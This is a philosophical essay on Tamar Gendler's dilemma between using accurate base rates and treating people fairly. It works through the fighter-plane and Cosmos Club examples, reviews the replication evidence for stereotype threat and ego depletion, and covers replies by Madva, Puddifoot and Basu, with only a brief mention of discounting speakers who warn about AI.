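# Gendler's dilemma between accurate base rates and equal treatment, applied to judging speakers who warn of AI risk

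## What is Gendler's dilemma?

Gendler's dilemma is a problem in epistemology, the study of knowledge and belief. It arises for people who live in a society where injustice has left social groups statistically different (in occupation, income or arrest rates, say) and who reject the attitudes that such differences encourage. According to the dilemma, these people must either neglect base rates, which are how common a trait is in each group, or carry associations they reject. The Yale philosopher Tamar Szabó Gendler argued in *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias* (2011) that both options damage a person's thinking. Implicit bias is an automatic and often unwanted tendency to link people with certain traits because of their social group. Most later readers have discussed a blunter version of the dilemma, which says that nobody in an unjust society can be both accurate about people and fair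 to them.

The dilemma may also apply to testimony, where someone believes a claim because another person makes it. A hearer who gives a warning about AI less credence because of the kind of person who issues it, before weighing that person's record or reasons, seems to be sacrificing fairness for accuracy. However, it would take an argument to show that this case is like Gendler's own.

### A plane at twilight

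Before discussing race, Gendler works through an exercise from a CIA handbook on intelligence analysis. During the Vietnam War, a fighter attacks an American reconnaissance flight at twilight, and the American pilot identifies the fighter as Cambodian. In tests under similar conditions, with half the planes marked Vietnamese and half Cambodian, this pilot identified 80% correctly. But 85% of the fighters in the area are Vietnamese and 15% are Cambodian. How likely is it that the fighter was Cambodian?

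Most people given the problem in this form answer well above 50%, and many say about 80%. The right answer is 41%. If the pilot encounters 85 Vietnamese and 15 Cambodian fighters and identifies 80% of each kind correctly, he calls 68 of the Vietnamese planes Vietnamese and 17 Cambodian. He calls 12 of the Cambodian planes Cambodian and 3 Vietnamese. So he reports a Cambodian plane 29 times and is right 12 times, or 41% of the time. He identifies most planes correctly, but Cambodian planes are so rare that his mistaken reports of them outnumber his correct ones.

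Odds give the same result more quickly. Before the pilot reports anything, the odds that the plane is Cambodian are 15 to 85. He says "Cambodian" 80% of the time when the plane is Cambodian and 20% of the time when it is Vietnamese, so he is four times as likely to say it when it is true as when it is false. This factor of four is called the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the 15 by 4 gives odds of 60 to 85, or 12 to 17, which is again a probability of 12 in 29.

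People who answer 80% have ignored the mix of planes in the area. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect, and Gendler treats it as a plain failure of reasoning, because anyone who wants to be rational has to take base rates into account. An analyst who answered 15%, going by the mix of planes and ignoring the pilot, would make the opposite mistake. The pilot's report is individuating evidence, meaning evidence about this particular case rather than the group, and it nearly triples the chance that the plane was Cambodian.

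### The coat check

In the summer of 1995 the historian John Hope Franklin, author of *From Slavery to Freedom*, was about to receive the Presidential Medal of Freedom, the highest civilian honour in the United States. The evening before the ceremony, he hosted a dinner for some friends at the Cosmos Club, a private club in Washington where he was a member. As they walked through the building, a woman called him over, handed him her coat check and ordered him to bring her coat. Franklin patiently told her that all the attendants were in uniform, and that if she took the check to one of them, perhaps she could get her coat.

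The woman's mistake was insulting, but Gendler observes that it does not look like base-rate neglect. Franklin had been the club's first black member and was still one of very few, while nearly all of its numerous attendants were black men. A black man in the lobby was therefore much more likely to work at the club than to belong to it. Although people are poor at using percentages they are told, they are rather good at using frequencies they have learned from experience, and a regular visitor could have learned this one without putting it into words.

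Gendler says the probability was "perhaps" high enough to make it rational for the woman to take Franklin for an employee even though he was wearing a suit. The arithmetic of the jet example suggests that Gendler was right to hedge. She gives no figures, but suppose that nineteen of every twenty black men in the building are staff, which makes the odds 19 to 1 in favour of "attendant". Suppose also that one attendant in a hundred is out of uniform and that members never wear the uniform. Ordinary clothes are then a hundred times as probable on a member as on an attendant, so the odds fall to 19 to 100, and the chance that the man is an attendant falls to about 16%. On those numbers, the woman reasoned badly by the standard of the jet example, because she relied on a good base rate and ignored the individuating evidence of the suit.

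In *Morality Does Not Encroach*, Goodsell and Hawthorne (2024) defend Gendler's use of the case, but they say only that the belief was plausibly well supported, depending on the details. That seems right, and the dilemma remains. If the attendants had also worn suits, Franklin's dress would not have distinguished him from them. The base rate would then have favoured the woman's guess, but the guess would have been no less galling to Franklin.

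After making her readers uneasy about the woman, Gendler bets that most of them believed Franklin was black before she told them. She had mentioned the title of his book on purpose, and she had cut one word from his story about the coat check. Franklin wrote that a *white* woman had called him out, and leaving that word in would have revealed his race. Much like the woman, readers who guessed his race used what they knew about race in America to draw a conclusion about a stranger from very little information.

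They also happened to be right, but Gendler doubts they deserve much credit for it. In one list of the best books on the history of slavery, she could find no author of African descent among the seven, so a reader who reasoned from Franklin's title was probably going by what seemed fitting rather than by a sound base rate. The reader's guess did nothing to Franklin, whereas the woman gave him an order, but Gendler's argument is about the habit of mind they share.

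### From categories to a dilemma

Gendler gives two reasons why nobody can do without the habit. The world contains far more detail than a human mind can handle, and any single encounter reveals only a few of the features that matter. People therefore fill in the rest from what they know about similar things. Even a nine-month-old who finds that a toy rattles will expect similar-looking toys to rattle too.

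Adults do the same with one another. In *Bias and Knowledge*, Beeghly describes a father who rushes into an emergency room with an unconscious child and grabs the first person he sees in a white coat. He is relying on a stereotype, which much of this literature defines neutrally as an attitude that ties a trait more strongly to members of one group than to others. Such stereotypes can be true or false. The father's will usually lead him to a doctor, but not in a hospital where the doctors wear blue scrubs.

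In an unjust society, some stereotypes about social groups will be true. Beeghly's example is the belief that women are empathetic. Where parents raise girls to value empathy, and women fill the jobs that call for it, women may well be more empathetic than men on average, and somebody who believes this may have good grounds. Katherine Puddifoot, in *Stereotypes, Epistemic Dilemmas and Epistemic Dispositions*, uses a case closer to the Cosmos Club. Alexandra Wilson, a black barrister in Britain, has described how people at court repeatedly took her for a defendant. Women and ethnic minorities are scarce among British barristers, especially at senior levels, so the association between barristers and white men is an accurate stereotype, meaning a generalisation about a social group that matches a real statistical difference. Calling a stereotype accurate doesn't imply anything about why the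 difference exists. Gendler takes it as obvious that the racial differences in American crime rates come from the country's legacy of racial injustice.

Some unwelcome generalisations are true, but the dilemma arises only because of how learning them affects the mind. Gendler explains this effect with a term she coined, alief, which means an automatic, habitual response that can conflict with what a person believes. Her example is a visitor on the glass walkway that projects over the Grand Canyon. The visitor is certain that the glass will hold, but she trembles, keeps glancing down at the river, and feels a strong urge to get off. Her alief combines the look of a cliff edge, a sense of danger, and the beginnings of a retreat. Although she believes that the walkway is solid, she *alieves* that it is precarious. Argument does little to change an alief, so she may do better to look away or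 ask a friend to block her path.

Gendler claims that racial associations work in the same way. A person may fully believe that the races are equal and still, because of where she grew up, feel briefly alarmed by a black stranger. Gendler quotes the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson, who said how painful it was to hear footsteps behind him in the street, think of robbery, then look round, see a white person and feel relieved. Jackson plainly did not endorse that relief, but knowing the stereotype was enough to produce it.

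Not everyone accepts that aliefs exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias* (2015) lists several philosophers who doubt that the look, the feeling and the urge form a single kind of mental state, and some who think that people like Jackson simply hold contradictory beliefs. The dilemma does not seem to depend on who is right. Andy Egan, a critic of alief, accepts the dilemma. The argument requires only that the unwanted responses are automatic and that rejecting them does not stop them.

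With that in hand, the argument goes like this:

1. People have to sort the world, other people included, into categories, and to expect of new members what they have found in old ones.
2. In a society shaped by racial injustice, some traits really are more common in one racial group than in another.
3. Anyone who encodes such a regularity (takes it in and retains it, whether or not she notices doing so) acquires automatic associations along with it, and members of the group will trigger these even if she rejects them.
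4. The associations, and the effort of holding them down, use up attention and self-control that she needs for other things.
5. Anyone who does not encode the regularity is guilty of base-rate neglect.
6. So a person who lives in such a society and rejects the associations pays an epistemic cost whichever she does.

An epistemic cost is a loss in knowledge, accuracy or mental capacity, and an ethical cost is a wrong or unfairness done to the person judged. For the fourth step, Gendler relies on psychological experiments about recognising faces, taking tests and tiring after conversations across racial lines, and critics have disputed all three. Her argument depends at least as much on the third step, where she calls the associations "inevitable". If someone could know the statistics without having them come to mind at the wrong moment, that side of the dilemma would be much weaker.

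Gendler states the dilemma twice. Early in the paper she offers a slogan, which she admits is not completely accurate: either one is worse off for failing to encode base rates and other background information, or one must "expend epistemic energy regulating the inevitable associations" that this information brings. In her conclusion she describes the choice as one between "explicit irrationality through base-rate neglect" and "implicit irrationality through encoding associations that you reflectively reject".

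Both horns are forms of irrationality, but of different kinds. Neglecting the base rate leaves a person with a worse estimate of how things are. A person who encodes it may have an excellent estimate, but keeps having reactions that conflict with their considered judgement and has to spend effort restraining them. In stating the two horns, Gendler does not mention any unfairness to the person judged.

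Morality still matters here, because the argument applies only to people who disavow the associations. In an earlier paper, from 2008, Gendler listed another way out, which is to change one's ideals to fit the associations. Egan has a similar list of three options, and Madva, in *Virtue, Social Knowledge, and Implicit Bias*, gives them short names. *Status quo* is to go on using the stereotypes unreflectively or even come to endorse them, *suppression* is to use the categories while fighting the thoughts that come with them, and *ignorance* is to do without the information. A contented racist takes the first option and has nothing to suppress, so the burden of suppression falls on the people who are trying to resist, which is a bleak feature of the argument. Their commitment to equality explains why the associations are unwelcome, but the losses the argument describes are still losses of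 knowledge and mental capacity.

### Where fairness comes in

Many people know the dilemma as a conflict between accuracy and fairness, mostly because of a sentence at the end of Gendler's discussion of base rates. She writes there that people whose society is organised around race apparently cannot be "both rational and equitable". Just before this, she argues that as long as crime rates differ between racial groups, a perfectly rational decision-maker will behave differently towards members of different races. She also quotes the psychologists Hal Arkes and Philip Tetlock, who argue that if courts demanded less evidence before convicting members of a small group with a higher crime rate, overall crime would fall and more innocent people would go to prison.

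That is clearly a conflict between accuracy and fairness. Yet Gendler calls the point about trials peripheral to her paper, and in her conclusion, a few lines after the famous sentence, she returns to the two kinds of irrationality. Still, she meant the sentence. In *The accidental racist*, a student newspaper report of a campus talk by Gendler, Reid has her making nearly the same claim, that in a society structured by race, citizens cannot be fully rational and anti-racist. She probably held both views but argued at length for only one.

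Later philosophers took up the other. Madva quotes the sentence about being rational and equitable and builds on it what he calls a moral-epistemic dilemma, in which goods such as knowing demographic facts conflict with goods such as treating people fairly and as individuals. Puddifoot (2017), in *Dissolving the epistemic/ethical dilemma over implicit bias*, presents the problem as a choice between responding to everyone in an egalitarian way and responding in the way most likely to produce true beliefs. Goodsell and Hawthorne see the central problem as what they call "Gendler's tragedy", that the evidence can require an attitude one would morally prefer not to have. In one of their examples, Victor visits a company where he hopes to impress the managers. He knows that many women work there but very few of them are in management. When he hears two women talking outside the office, he relaxes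 because he thinks they are unlikely to be managers, but they are. It is hard to be comfortable with his reasoning, even though it is also hard to find a mistake in it.

The six-step argument can be called the epistemic version of the dilemma, and the later one the fairness version. In both, a person who ignores the statistics judges less accurately. Using the statistics harms the person's own thinking in the epistemic version, and treats someone else unfairly in the fairness version. Both versions require the stereotype to be accurate. As Madva remarks, a false or unjustified belief presents no dilemma, because it has nothing in its favour to begin with.

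The fairness version must also connect believing a statistic with treating a person unfairly, since it seems possible to do the first without the second. Goodsell and Hawthorne argue that even if the woman at the Cosmos Club was justified in thinking that Franklin was staff, a person with decent moral sensitivity would not have demanded her coat from a man who wasn't in uniform. Gendler can answer that the alief affects behaviour whatever the believer intends. Other philosophers make the connection more directly, holding that the belief itself can wrong the person it is about, regardless of what the believer does.

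What counts as a good objection depends heavily on which version is at stake. Critics who dispute the psychology are objecting to the epistemic version. If the trouble with faces, tests and tiredness turns out to be slight, or to have some other source, the fourth step fails. The fairness version survives, because a statistic can lead to unfair treatment even if the person who uses it suffers no harm. In her chapter on epistemic dispositions, Puddifoot discusses only the epistemic version and tries to repair it by replacing Gendler's harms with others, such as misremembering what a person did or misreading her ambiguous behaviour. Puddifoot's 2017 paper uses the same kind of material against the fairness version. If stereotyping distorts judgement even when the stereotype is accurate, the fair choice will often be the accurate one too, so the supposed conflict is smaller. Madva proposes that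 people keep their knowledge of stereotypes but train themselves so that it comes to mind only when it is relevant, which would help with both versions if it works.

Only the fairness version matters to the debate over moral encroachment, the view that moral considerations affect whether a belief is justified or counts as knowledge. Philosophers who hold this view typically deny that a belief can be a faultless response to the evidence and still wrong somebody. Suppressing an unwanted association takes the same effort whether or not they are right.

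Arguments about speakers also mostly need the fairness version. If people discount someone's warning because of the class she belongs to, her complaint is that they have treated her unfairly, and she is unlikely to care whether the discounting has tired them out. The epistemic version applies only where a hearer has an association that he himself rejects, as he might about a speaker's race or gender. The jet example gives only limited guidance here, although it also involves deciding how far to trust what somebody says. The 85% is a fact about planes, and the 80% is the pilot's own test score, so nobody had to estimate his reliability from the record of other pilots like him.

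## How strong is the evidence for the costs, and can they be avoided?

The best supported of the three psychological findings behind the epistemic version of the dilemma is the one least related to base rates.

### Recognising faces

In a typical experiment, participants look at perhaps twelve black and twelve white faces, one after another. A little later they see a second series that mixes old faces with new ones, and they say which they have seen before. When the faces are of another race, people miss more of the old ones and wrongly "recognise" more of the new ones. Gendler cites a 2001 review by Meissner and Brigham that found both errors consistently across nearly 40 studies with more than 5,000 participants, and eyewitnesses make the same errors.

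Practice explains part of this, since people who grow up mostly among their own race get better at telling those faces apart. Gendler concentrates on another possible cause. A white viewer may use some of her limited attention to register that a face is black, while she registers no race in a white face and so has attention left for another detail, such as the eyebrows. White participants do find one black face in a grid of white faces faster than one white face among black ones, much as people spot a Q among Os more easily than an O among Qs.

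However, people also remember faces of their own race better when they believe that the person attends their university or supports their team. The philosopher Joshua Mugg, who disputes all three of Gendler's costs, concludes that the damage comes from sorting people into insiders and outsiders, not from racism. His reading seems fair, although people in a society organised around race will often sort one another by race.

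### Stereotype threat

Stereotype threat is a fall in performance when something reminds people of a negative stereotype about their own group. In 1995 Claude Steele and Joshua Aronson gave black and white college students half an hour of hard verbal questions from the Graduate Record Exam, an American test for entry to postgraduate study. They told some students that the test measured intellectual ability and others that it was a laboratory exercise in problem solving. After the researchers adjusted for earlier scores on the SAT, the college entrance test, black students did worse than white students on the "ability" test and equally well on the "exercise". Because of the adjustment, the "exercise" result means that black and white students with the same SAT scores did equally well. It doesn't show that the two groups had the same average.

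By the time Gendler wrote, hundreds of studies had reported the effect. In one study, Asian American girls in some age groups did better on a maths test after a task that drew attention to their ethnicity, and worse after a task that drew attention to their gender.

Later and larger tests have found much less support for stereotype threat, at least for women and maths. *The influence of gender stereotype threat on mathematics test scores of Dutch high school students* (2019) was a registered report, meaning the researchers fixed their methods and a journal reviewed them before any results came in. The researchers tested 2,064 pupils aged 13 and 14 and found no effect on the girls overall, or on girls who were anxious about maths or cared most about it, for whom the theory predicts a larger effect. In *Registered Replication Report*, Stoevenbelt, Flore and colleagues repeated a well-known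 2005 experiment nine times. On average, the women under threat did not score differently from the women in the low-threat groups.

Mary Murphy, who defends the theory in *The Report of Stereotype Threat's Demise Has Been Greatly Exaggerated*, answers that the effect depends on time and place. If fewer people now think women are bad at maths, a reminder of the stereotype should do less harm. She cites a forthcoming meta-analysis, which pools earlier studies, in which the effect on women's maths scores has weakened over time but the effect of racial stereotypes has not. Changing attitudes could explain the failed replications, but so could small early studies that exaggerated the effect, and we can't tell which from the failures alone.

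Gendler's argument needs evidence about race, and that evidence is thinner. Alston, Darity and colleagues repeated the earlier design at a historically black university and found no effect on black students, whether the experimenter was a black woman or a white man. The study covered a single university of an unusual kind, so it is weak evidence about black students elsewhere. The Psychological Science Accelerator, a network of psychology laboratories, planned a far larger test with about 2,700 black students at 27 American sites, comparing three ways of raising stereotype threat with three ways of lowering it. A study of that size would provide much better evidence than anything Gendler had.

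### Performance after interracial contact

Jennifer Richeson and her colleagues studied white college students who had taken the Implicit Association Test. This test measures how much faster people sort faces and words when, say, black faces share a response with unpleasant words than when they share one with pleasant words. Each student then talked to a black or white person introduced as the laboratory manager. Afterwards the students did a Stroop task, in which they had to name the ink colour of words that spelled out a different colour. Doing this quickly requires suppressing the urge to read the word, so psychologists treat slow answers as a sign of weakened self-control.

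On average, students did worse on the next task after talking to the black manager, although the conversations were polite. The students whose test results showed the strongest negative associations did worst. Brain imaging also showed differences in areas involved in self-control. Gendler infers that these students had spent effort suppressing responses they rejected and had less left for the task.

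Psychologists call this kind of tiring ego depletion, and the general theory is now in doubt. Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, tested it in 23 laboratories with more than 2,000 participants and found an effect close to zero. Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, got a similar result with 36 laboratories and about 3,500 participants. A smaller failed replication is closer to Gendler's topic. It repeated a 2012 study and found that stereotype threat made no difference to Stroop scores. FORRT, an organisation that keeps an atlas of replications, lists it in the entry for *The role of prevention focus under stereotype threat*.

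None of these studies repeated Richeson's experiment, so students may really have answered more slowly after an interracial conversation, perhaps because they were still anxious about how it had gone. But the failures remove the main reason for thinking that suppressing an association must drain a limited supply of self-control.

Mugg objects on different grounds, suggesting that regularly suppressing a response may strengthen self-control. Some researchers believe this happens to bilingual people, who constantly hold back one of their languages. In *Stereotypes, Epistemic Dilemmas and Epistemic Dispositions*, Puddifoot points out that nobody has settled whether suppressing bias has this benefit. Even if it does in the long run, suppressing bias could still tire people in the short term.

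### Which of these costs belong to the dilemma?

Someone who knew no racial statistics would still see that a face was black, and according to the explanation Gendler favours, this is enough to make her miss a detail. A black student who knew no such statistics could still know that other people think black students less able. Steele holds that people need not believe a stereotype to suffer from stereotype threat, since worrying that others will apply it to them is enough.

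Puddifoot takes this to show that stereotype threat is not a cost of holding a stereotype. Gendler has an answer, because she says that her costs come from having encoded a stereotype, whether or not one endorses it. But the student has encoded a fact about other people's opinions, not a base rate for ability. Neglecting base rates would therefore not help anyone avoid either of these costs, and a cost that arises whichever option people choose cannot help to make the choice a dilemma.

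Only the third finding has the right structure, because its cost comes from restraining an association that came with something the person learned. Some critics say that this is a cost of suppressing a bias, not of having one, but Gendler's slogan already places the cost in the effort of "regulating" the associations. Her real difficulty is that this cost depends on the theory that has replicated worst. To survive, the epistemic version of the dilemma needs a cost that has the right structure and stronger evidence behind it.

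### Forbidden base rates

As evidence for the other side of the dilemma, base-rate neglect, Gendler cites experiments on "forbidden base rates" that Philip Tetlock and his colleagues published in 2000. Forbidden base rates are statistics that a careful reasoner would use but that deeply offend a religious or political community.

In the scenario Madva reproduces, an insurance executive is deciding whether to sell home insurance in six towns. In three of them, fires and break-ins damage 10% of the houses each year, and in the other three less than 1%. Participants who read nothing about race tended to say that he should charge more in the risky towns. Others read that the risky towns were 85% black and the safer towns 85% white, and they insisted that he should charge the same everywhere. Political liberals were especially firm. Gendler describes this as a kind of "epistemic self-censorship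 on non-epistemic grounds".

Madva disagrees, because the participants were told only that the researchers were interested in how people make judgements, not what the decision was supposed to achieve. Someone who reads about risk and premiums will probably assume the aim is profit. Once the scenario mentions race, the same reader may assume the aim is to avoid adding to an injustice. Tetlock's own report supports this reading. Liberals were no more inclined than others to challenge the statistics or to claim that equal premiums would be more profitable. They said it was wrong to harm people already disadvantaged. Madva thinks a proper test would give everyone the aim of maximising profit, and then see whether mentioning race still made them overlook the figures.

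The insurance case is also weaker evidence because, unlike the Cosmos Club case, it doesn't require anyone to infer something about a person from race. Johnson already knows how often houses are damaged in each town. A participant who wants equal premiums gives up some of the company's money, but she can still fully believe that losses in one set of towns are over ten times those in the other. Gendler allows that people could take the figures into account and then set them aside to spread risk fairly. She doubts that Tetlock's participants were doing this, because people in his related experiments seemed anxious to avoid having impure thoughts at all.

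Later experiments came closer to measuring belief. In *The base rate principle and the fairness principle in social judgment*, Cao and Banaji (2016) told participants that one of two people, Jonathan and Elizabeth, was a doctor and the other a nurse. When asked outright who the doctor was, participants favoured neither, but their responses on an implicit measure favoured Jonathan. After they learned that Elizabeth was the doctor, their stated beliefs changed to match, but their implicit responses continued to follow the base rate.

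In their next study, *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others*, Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2019) asked participants to evaluate someone who had judged two people differently because of their groups, although the two had behaved identically. Participants considered him less moral and less intelligent, shared less money with him, and even paid to punish him. Yet when they judged such a pair themselves, they too used the base rate.

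Many people who condemn the use of base rates still appear to use them, so actual ignorance of the rates seems rarer than Gendler's choice between ignorance and suppression would suggest. But the 2016 result supports her claim that associations persist in people who reject them, even when those people have just learned that the association is wrong about the person they are judging.

### Changing the surroundings

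In a 2017 paper, Charles Lassiter and Nathan Ballantyne accept that people in an unequal society will absorb its regularities, but deny that the costs must follow, because stored information does no direct harm until something activates it. A person can therefore avoid the harm by arranging her surroundings so that nothing activates the information. In a later exchange with Mugg on the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, Lassiter calls this view localism. He expects people to get better at designing such surroundings as they learn more about what triggers stereotypes, though he admits there may be practical limits.

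Lassiter and Ballantyne argue that failing to bring a base rate to mind is not the same as neglecting it. In their example, Jones bakes a cake for a party without remembering that one of the guests is lactose-intolerant. He has failed to bring a relevant fact to mind, but nobody would accuse him of base-rate neglect. They are right about that, but his forgetting still leaves a guest who can't eat the cake. If the missing information matters, a person is worse off without it whatever we call the failure, so localism works best where the information doesn't matter.

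It also works only where people can control what they see. A hiring panel can remove names from applications, but a doctor usually has to meet and examine her patients. She may also need to know their social group. In *Stereotyping Patients*, Puddifoot imagines a patient from a poor district where bad housing has caused many cases of lead poisoning. Its symptoms, such as headaches and poor concentration, fit many other conditions, so a doctor who doesn't consider where the patient comes from may never think of lead.

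Historically black universities may show that a whole institution can provide the right surroundings. Duke University (2022) reported that Darity and his co-authors found no stereotype threat at one of them and wondered whether such universities protect their students from it. *Racial Identity, Local Majority Status, and Stereotype Threat* (Wallace, Russ and colleagues, 2025), a study of students' willingness to take risks at a historically black university, also suggests that being in the local majority may help. However, finding no effect at one university is evidence of protection only if the effect is real elsewhere.

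Attempts to shield students in ordinary schools and colleges have a poor record. FORRT's entry for *Reducing the Racial Achievement Gap* lists three failed replications of a self-affirmation exercise in which students reflect on what they value. One was precise enough to rule out all but very small benefits.

### Controlling what comes to mind

Madva thinks people can do much of this work in their own heads. He relies on accessibility, the ease with which information comes to mind. Suppose several people in Montreal tell a visitor that the city's elderly are exceptionally good drivers. The visitor might look more kindly on old taxi drivers for fifteen minutes, but he has heard the opposite all his life, and his old view would soon return. He would still know what the locals had told him, but it would no longer come to mind as easily. So people can know a generalisation without it intruding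 on their thinking, and Gendler's word "inevitable" is too strong.

The evidence that people can control accessibility comes mostly from short laboratory tasks. In one, participants press "shoot" if a person is holding a gun and "don't shoot" if the person is holding a phone. Many participants, including African Americans, are quicker to shoot unarmed black people than unarmed white people. Mendoza and colleagues found in 2010 that this bias shrank when participants first formed the plan "If I see a gun, then I will shoot!" In another experiment, people who had just recalled times they were creative became slower to recognise stereotypical words after seeing a black face. Madva stresses that such methods take little effort once in place, so they should avoid the exhaustion that Gendler associates with suppression.

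He makes only a modest claim for these methods, comparing them to learning a language with flashcards, which is useful but doesn't make anyone fluent. It also matters that race is irrelevant in the shooting task. Participants only need to judge whether the object is a gun, so they lose nothing if they stop thinking about race.

In *Stereotyping, Rationality, & the Cognitive Architecture of Virtue*, Madva says that people should recall stereotypes "when and only when they are relevant". But it is hard for someone to know whether a statistic is relevant before she has thought of it. She can plan for situations she expects, such as reading job applications or chairing a meeting, but it is harder to plan for unexpected ones, such as meeting a stranger in a lobby.

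Madva advises using a stereotype when it is relevant. That seems right as a response to the epistemic version of the dilemma, since a person who deliberately consults a statistic and then puts it aside has little to suppress. But it doesn't resolve the fairness version when a relevant statistic would lead her to treat somebody unfairly. Madva suspects that such cases are hard to find and that an apparent conflict is often a sign that we have chosen the wrong aim, but he admits he has no argument that they are impossible.

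### Can an accurate stereotype make judgements worse?

Puddifoot argues that even an accurate and relevant stereotype often does more harm than good, because it distorts how people handle everything else they know about a person. The replies discussed so far have assumed that such a stereotype helps.

Some of her evidence concerns memory. In a 1981 experiment by Cohen, participants all watched the same film of a woman, but some thought she was a waitress and others thought she was a librarian. The first group was more likely to remember that she drank beer, and the second that she wore glasses. Other evidence concerns ambiguous behaviour. In 1976, Duncan showed people a film in which one person shoved another. 75% called the shove violent when a black person shoved a white person, but only 17% did when a white person shoved a black person.

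Puddifoot applies this to a panel hiring a scientist. One applicant has taken maternity leave and held a fellowship at a prestigious foreign institution. If the panel associates science with men, it is likely to remember the leave, forget the fellowship and conclude that she isn't committed to her career. Even if most scientists are men, that fact is very weak evidence about her, and it has led the panel to misread her application, which is much better evidence.

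In terms of the jet example, the panel has used the base rate twice, first as a starting point and then in interpreting the evidence. Some invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose 40% of the applicants from a group are suitable, and one applicant's file is ten times as probable if she is suitable as if she isn't. The odds that she is suitable are then 400 to 60, a probability of 87%. If the panel ignored the base rate and started from even odds, it would arrive at 91%, which is only slightly too high. If it used the base rate but also let it halve the weight of the file, from a factor of ten to a factor of five, it would arrive at 77%, a much larger mistake.

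In the plane example, by contrast, ignoring the base rate causes a much larger error. It gives 80% where the right answer is 41%, while using the base rate but halving the weight of the pilot's report gives 26%. Puddifoot's argument is therefore most convincing when the evidence about the individual is strong and the groups differ only moderately. She claims that the benefits of avoiding stereotypes "vastly outweigh" the costs in a case like the panel's, but she argues for this by listing the distortions without measuring them.

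The distortions are also less uniform than Puddifoot's 2017 paper suggests. Participants in Cohen's experiment who knew the woman's job beforehand remembered 7% more about her than those who learned it afterwards. Puddifoot reasonably replies that a smaller, more balanced set of memories may be better than a larger, biased one. But she acknowledges in her later chapter that stereotypes sometimes help people remember information that contradicts the stereotype.

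Still, she has found costs that fit the dilemma better than Gendler's do. They come from applying the stereotype and can arise even when it is accurate. She does not recommend ignorance as the cure. A panel can know that women are scarce in science and still remove the names from the applications and give itself enough time to read them. In a 1991 study by Martell, evaluators who were rushed and distracted rated the work of male police officers above that of female officers, and this difference faded when evaluators could concentrate.

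Whether a dilemma remains is partly a matter of definition. In his guide *Epistemic Dilemmas*, Nick Hughes describes a paradigm epistemic dilemma as a situation where epistemic norms forbid every option and no option is better than the rest. Puddifoot's panel has a better option. Choosing it may involve some loss, but hard decisions often do without being tragic.

### When the statistic is all there is

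Puddifoot concedes that her argument does not cover someone who knows only which group a person belongs to. With no individuating evidence, there is nothing for the stereotype to distort, and using it makes a correct judgement more likely. Her example is judging whether a randomly chosen woman is a scientist, and she notes that women made up only 13% of people working in the sciences in Britain in 2014. But that is the share of scientists who are women, and most men aren't scientists either, so the figure is better suited to guessing the sex of a randomly chosen scientist. Someone who always guesses "man" will be right 87% of the time, compared with half the time if he tosses a coin, and better habits of memory and attention will not close that gap.

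Puddifoot says such cases are "few and far between". This is plausible for hiring panels, which have files to read, but less so for brief encounters between strangers. Even in those encounters, more evidence is often easy to get, and the woman at the Cosmos Club could have looked for a uniform.

In *IV—Lost in (Modal) Space*, Jessie Munton (2023) gives a reason for sometimes neglecting base rates that doesn't depend on distortion. She argues that matching one's beliefs closely to the evidence may help one know how the world is while making it harder to learn how it could be. For example, someone who expects every scientist to be a man may be slow to see how easily things could have been otherwise. If she is right, neglecting the base rate has an epistemic benefit even in the bare case. But that benefit doesn't help someone who has to guess correctly now, so he must still choose between knowing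 how the world is and learning how it could be.

The replies therefore make the dilemma rarer without removing it. In the bare case, the epistemic version loses most of its force, because the guesser can use the statistic openly and there is little reason to think this will exhaust him. The fairness version is hardest here, because his guess is as accurate as his information allows, but a woman he is wrong about has had no chance to show him that she is an exception.

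## Can moral considerations change what the evidence permits us to believe?

Philosophers mainly test the fairness version of the dilemma on the bare case, where someone knows only which group a person belongs to. In *Radical Moral Encroachment*, Basu simplifies the Cosmos Club example by imagining a Washington club where male guests and male staff all wear tuxedos. On a busy night there are about 500 guests, five of them black, and 50 staff, all black. Agnes wants her coat, sees a black man standing to one side, and tells her friend that he is a member of staff. Fifty of the 55 black people in the building are staff, so the chance that she is right is 91%. Most people would believe that it will rain tomorrow on a 90% forecast, so the question is whether Agnes may likewise believe that the man is staff.

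### Basu's map of the answers

In *The Specter of Normative Conflict*, Basu sorts the possible answers. The first, which she attributes to Gendler, is that Agnes faces a true dilemma. Basu illustrates this with Ginny, who has promised to see one film with Fred and another with George, but the town has one cinema and tonight is the last showing of both. A "dilemmist" tells Ginny that she ought to keep both promises. This is useless as advice, but it explains why she will feel that she owes something to whichever friend she lets down. Agnes, likewise, must either disregard good evidence or make an assumption about a man because of his race.

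The philosopher Jennifer Saul worries about how people would use this answer. She thinks the claim that opposing racism makes people irrational suits a right-wing story about "politically correct thought-police" who try to stop others from facing hard truths. She accepts that Gendler didn't intend this, and her worry doesn't show that Gendler is wrong, because people can misuse a true claim. The worry also applies to some of the alternatives. In *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment*, Gardiner criticises the view that Basu prefers and observes that racists would be delighted to hear that their opponents refuse to assess the evidence impartially.

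Pluralists hold that there are many separate "oughts" and no further fact about which one to follow. On this view, Agnes morally ought not to assume that the man is staff, but epistemically she ought to. Pluralism is hard to accept when one consideration clearly outweighs the other. Someone who sees a child drowning has a selfish reason to keep his clothes dry and a moral reason to jump in, and surely he should jump in, all things considered.

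Perhaps, then, either moral or evidential reasons take priority. Basu doubts that evidential reasons could, and cites Mark Nelson's argument that nobody has a duty to believe anything. Evidence for a claim P also supports "P or Q" for any other claim Q, so a duty to believe whatever the evidence supports would require infinitely many beliefs. If Nelson is right, Agnes can avoid at least one form of the dilemma by having no belief about the man, though she would find it harder to avoid having some degree of confidence.

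Others appeal to what a person ought to do all things considered. Basu cites David Copp in reply, who asks what could rank one standard, such as morality, above the rest. A moral standard that puts morality first is no more impressive than a rule of etiquette that puts etiquette first. If the ranking comes from some higher standard, then morality was not the highest. This argument may prove too much, since it would also undermine the verdict about the drowning child. Basu's own answer is that Agnes faces no conflict, because morality helps determine how much evidence is enough.

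### How moral encroachment works

Evidentialists hold that whether a belief is justified depends only on the evidence. Basu replies that evidence can make a claim more or less probable, but it can't settle how probable the claim must be before someone may believe it. Suppose a waiter is "pretty sure" that none of the dishes contain nuts. A diner who merely dislikes nuts may believe him, but on the same evidence her companion Sarai, who could die from eating one, needs to hear more. Philosophers who accept this description of the case hold that practical stakes raise the threshold for justified belief, a view called pragmatic encroachment.

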